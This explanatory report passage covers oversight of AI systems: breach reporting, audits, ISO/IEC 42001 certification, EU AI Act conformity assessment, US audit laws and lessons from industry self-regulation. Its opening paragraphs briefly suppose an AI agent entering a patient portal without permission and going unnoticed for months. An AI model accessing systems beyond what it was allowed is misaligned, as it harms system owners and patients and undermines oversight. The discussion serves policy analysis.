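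A three-month delay is a problem even if the harm turns out to be small, because until the portal's owner knows about a breach, it cannot close the gap, check whether anyone else has used it or warn patients. Evidence also disappears. If a portal keeps its access logs for 90 days, an investigator who starts in late September will find no entries from early June.

Existing reporting duties are poorly suited to such a case. Data breach laws usually require a report from the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach that hurts nobody would probably not count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report goes to the EU's AI Office. If an agent entered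 a system without permission, a rule designed for agents would require the company running the agent to notify the system's owner within days of finding out.

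## Audits, certificates and evidence of compliance

Duties to report incidents, review decisions and hear appeals protect people only if companies carry them out, and most of the evidence on that is inside the companies. An audit lets somebody else look at it. Auditors can check a company's management system, its product or the decisions the product has actually made, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For the delivery platform's fraud software, the differences look like this:

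| What the auditor checks | Question | Typical evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Does the platform have people and procedures for controlling its AI, and does it use them? | Policies, minutes, training records, approvals of updates | Everyone follows the procedure and the software still locks out honest couriers |
| Product | Does the software meet its requirements in tests? | Test results, technical documentation | The platform uses a different threshold, or real couriers differ from those in the test data |
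| Decisions | Were the locks correct? | A random sample of real locks, investigated again | The sample misses rare errors, or comes too late for the courier |

A safety case can draw on all three kinds of evidence, but most certificates cover only one.

### One ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from start to finish

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, dates from December 2023. Certification is voluntary, and an outside firm carries it out. If the platform wanted a certificate, the process might go like this:

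1. The platform chooses the scope. It includes the fraud software but leaves out the AI agent that settles couriers' complaints, because that agent is new and its records are poor.
2. It writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, and assesses the risks and the possible effects on people such as couriers. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The platform records which ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.
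3. It runs the system for a few months, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results.
4. The certifier's auditors read the documents to see whether the platform is ready.
5. They then interview staff and sample the records. For example, they might pick ten updates to the fraud software and ask who approved each one.
6. If they find a major failure, such as the lack of any internal audit, the platform has to correct it before it gets the certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing approval, a credible plan is usually enough.
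7. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a shorter check at least once a year and repeat the full assessment before renewing it.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets out what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It builds on older rules for all certifiers of management systems, which bar a firm from certifying a system it recently helped set up. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

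Suppose the platform locks 5,000 accounts a month and 200 of them belong to honest couriers, an error rate of 4%. The auditors would check whether the platform had set a limit on errors, measured them and responded when they exceeded the limit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the platform chooses that limit. A company with a 5% limit could therefore pass and receive the same certificate as a rival with a 1% limit.

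The auditors would not normally reinvestigate the locks either. Even if they checked ten, they would have a 66% chance of finding no mistakes. A courier who has been locked out therefore learns almost nothing from the certificate about whether the lock was justified. The certificate does make it more likely that the platform kept a record of the decision and that somebody is responsible for it, which would help in an appeal.

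### Who checks a high-risk system in the EU

The EU AI Act will make some checks compulsory. They apply to high-risk systems, and the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores people who want a loan. The developer must complete a conformity assessment before it puts such a system on the market or into use. An outside assessor takes part only in some cases:

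| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, managing workers, credit and education | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require, often a notified body |

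A notified body is an assessor, often a private company, approved by a national authority. Under the Act's original text, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the procedure for most stand-alone systems "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the choice of procedure for biometric systems.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out how a developer assesses its own compliance with the EU AI Act. The developer verifies that its management system meets the Act's requirements, and examines its technical documentation to check that the product does too. It also checks that it designed the product, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

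The platform's account-locking software could therefore reach couriers across the EU without any outsider having examined it. The main argument for allowing this is that qualified assessors are scarce and a developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But an authority has to discover the problem before it can fine anyone. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, equality bodies and other bodies that enforce fundamental rights can get a developer's documents through the authority that supervises the market. Couriers do not have this power, so they would have to persuade one of those bodies to use it.

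When a notified body takes part, it examines the management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the management system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can also require further tests, or run its own if the developer's are unsatisfactory.

Outside assessment has failed badly when it concentrated on a company's management system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to inspect the devices or make unannounced visits, though it had to act if it saw signs that something was wrong. EU law on medical devices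 now requires unannounced visits.

### The first harmonised standard

A developer that assesses itself has to decide what the Act's general wording means in practice. Harmonised standards make this easier, because a developer that follows one is presumed to comply and doesn't have to prove from first principles that its method is good enough. An authority can still act if it shows that a product breaks the law.

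EN 18286, on management systems for developers, is the first standard to have this effect under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the European standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

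The draft that went out for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows what following the standard involves, though the final version may differ in places. A developer has to:

- write a strategy for meeting each legal requirement, and justify its own method with evidence where no harmonised standard applies
- assign responsibilities, including a specific role that answers for approving the measures against risk
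- turn the legal requirements into features that someone can test, and set numerical limits or other pass marks for the tests
- control its data and check its suppliers
- link each version of the software to its documentation and to the companies that received it
- review planned and unplanned changes for new risks
- monitor the system after release, report serious incidents and correct the causes of failures
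- review the whole management system at planned intervals.

The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the law, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. The difference matters when the customer is not the person at risk. A delivery platform might be happy with cheap software that locks out too many couriers, but under the draft the developer could not count the platform's satisfaction as quality.

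The draft gives affected people a weaker position than this definition suggests. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the draft says that a developer "should consider" consulting people about their fundamental rights. An annex describes how to do this well. The developer would start before designing anything, identify vulnerable groups, give people enough information to understand the system, and report back on what it did with their answers. One example says that "it is essential to consult workers" about software that manages them. But examples and recommendations are not binding, so under this wording a developer could still conform without consulting anyone affected.

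In the draft, the presumption covers only the duties to have a management system, monitor the product after release and draw up technical documentation. It does not cover the Act's requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy, for which the committee is writing other standards. Complying with EN 18286 can therefore show that a developer sets pass marks for accuracy and tests against them, but not that the pass marks are high enough.

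Companies that already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse much of their paperwork for the European draft, which adapts several of that standard's clauses and includes a table matching the two. ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the Act by itself.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the new standard "changes everything", because the standards for the product itself are still missing.

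### Postponed dates and older systems

The EU has also given developers more time. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, blames the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
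| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the developer of the account-locking software lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

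The exemption spares companies from reassessing every old system at once, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign them. Suppose the fraud software begins to lock out too many suburban couriers. If the repair counts as a significant design change, the developer has to put the whole system through conformity assessment, so it may prefer to adjust the threshold and keep the old design. Couriers would still have their rights under data protection and platform work law, which do not depend on when the developer first sold the software.

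### California sets rules for auditors

California has begun with the people who do the checking. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits of AI:

- SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models.
- AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody outside the register may carry out a covered audit.

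AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Illinois had gone further on who needs an audit, with a law its governor signed in July 2026 that requires major developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit every year.

OpenAI supported both Californian bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California was creating its own system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules.

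The alliance has a point about cost, because a company that sells across the United States might need a separate audit for each state. But a register mainly controls who may carry out an audit, and California could later accept audits based on an international standard. Waiting would also have left anyone free to use the title "AI auditor".

The scope of the audits is a more serious limitation. According to Xinhua, both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could complete one without finding out whether any particular refusal or dismissal was correct.

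### When the audited company pays

Registration alone cannot make an auditor independent. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would make the company switch auditors. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in India.

The state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

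Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, one of the main pollutants. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it was not, and the factories responded by polluting less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show which mattered most.

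The same approach would be harder to apply to automated decisions, because finding out whether a courier was honest takes an investigation, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon. A regulator could still investigate a small random share of the locks that an auditor had examined and publish how often its findings differed from the auditor's. Assigning auditors at random would be easier, since an authority with a register of them could draw names from it.

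Companies can also influence an audit by narrowing its subject or controlling who reads it. In January 2021 the hiring software company HireVue publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the audit had covered only tests for early-career applicants, and that readers had to accept restrictions on sharing the report before downloading it. The auditor may have done the work honestly, but HireVue publicised the audit as if it applied more broadly.

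Someone other than the company could pay for audits, but thorough testing is expensive. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026) summarises a panel in Delhi in February 2026, where Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership on AI gave the example of HELM, a Stanford University set of tests for language models. Running it took 12 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Ifayemi suggested matching the depth of the audit to the stakes. For example, a charity's scheduling tool might need only a published self-assessment, while software that refuses loans might need a full outside test.

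### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeated ones.

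The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

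This kind of audit comes closer to examining actual decisions than an ISO certificate does, but it measures only the balance between groups. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless, yet its impact ratios would be close to 1. The city's rules also let an employer rely in some cases on an audit that pools data from several employers, so the figures may not describe that employer's own hiring.

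In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers to see whether the employers had complied. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, and it does not have to tell anyone if it decides that the tool does not. If the law covered 60 of the 391 employers, the 18 reports would mean that 30% had published an audit, but if it covered 300, the figure would be 6%. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an employer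 with no audit on its website could be breaking the law or could be outside its scope.

Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. That may reflect well on the audited software, but the published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer with a bad result could decide that a person made the final decision and publish nothing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

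Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected applicants cannot tell whether software ranked the applications or whether an audit was due. The study and the review therefore show that this law was easy to avoid, but they do not show that compulsory audits fail. A legislature could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of whether it uses such a tool and why it thinks the law does or does not apply. An employer that filed nothing would clearly be in breach, and an inspector could check a random sample of the others.

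### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The record on voluntary commitments is mixed. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models before release, protection against theft, and public reports on what the models can and cannot do. Nine more companies joined later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what all 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score in that area was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

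The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing in public gets a zero, and one with good communications staff may score higher than its conduct warrants. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, but they could still name the standard they follow and have an outside assessor confirm it without making theft easier. Some of the commitments were so vague that a company could hardly fail to keep them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more specific and that companies publish evidence others can verify.

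The Partnership on AI has tried to track adoption of its own guidance. In its 2025 progress report on what developers do after releasing a model, it urged the leading companies to publish data on how people use their models. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership, said at the Delhi panel that there had been "some progress". A new international declaration had just included a commitment on usage data, and she hoped that standards for sharing it would follow. Usage data would help affected people if it showed, for example, how many customers use a model to screen tenants or job applicants, but it would not show whether the model screens them fairly.

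Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes two further projects, announced in July 2026. The Global AI Progress Hub is a public tracker where organisations report their actions and the results. An independent annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions have real-world effects.

The tracker makes promises easier to find and compare, but organisations choose what to put in it, and those with little to show can submit nothing. The annual report could correct for this if its assessors also examine those organisations and ask for evidence that companies did not volunteer. A useful entry from the delivery platform would give the share of sampled locks that were wrong, this year and last, rather than only reporting that it had adopted a fairness policy.

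### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have regulated themselves for much longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on matters such as preventing pollution, but for years the programme had no outside audits or serious penalties.

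*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

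In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, but in *Testing the Effects of Self-regulation on Industrial Accidents* they estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and alarms its workers and insurers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside. If so, voluntary programmes should do more to prevent robotaxi crashes, which can shut down the operator's business, than wrongful account locks, which cost a platform very little.

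Outside audits may also help. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, reduced their emissions more than similar facilities without a certificate. Neither standard sets limits on results, so the finding gives some reason to expect that certifying a management system can improve them. But regulators were already measuring these facilities' emissions, whereas nobody routinely measures wrongful refusals.

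The best-known success is in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from rival companies, inspect and rate each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the institute with a large improvement in safety, but stressed that it could also rely on the government regulator, which could close a plant. The regulator became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

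Reactor operators had an unusually strong incentive to watch each other, because another meltdown anywhere could have ended the industry. Robotaxi companies may have a similar incentive, since one company's crash can turn a city against all of them. Lenders and delivery platforms lack this incentive, because one company's mistake in refusing an applicant or locking out a courier seldom damages a competitor's business. Pressure on them to make accurate decisions would have to come from someone else, such as a regulator that samples decisions or a customer that insists on seeing the error rate.
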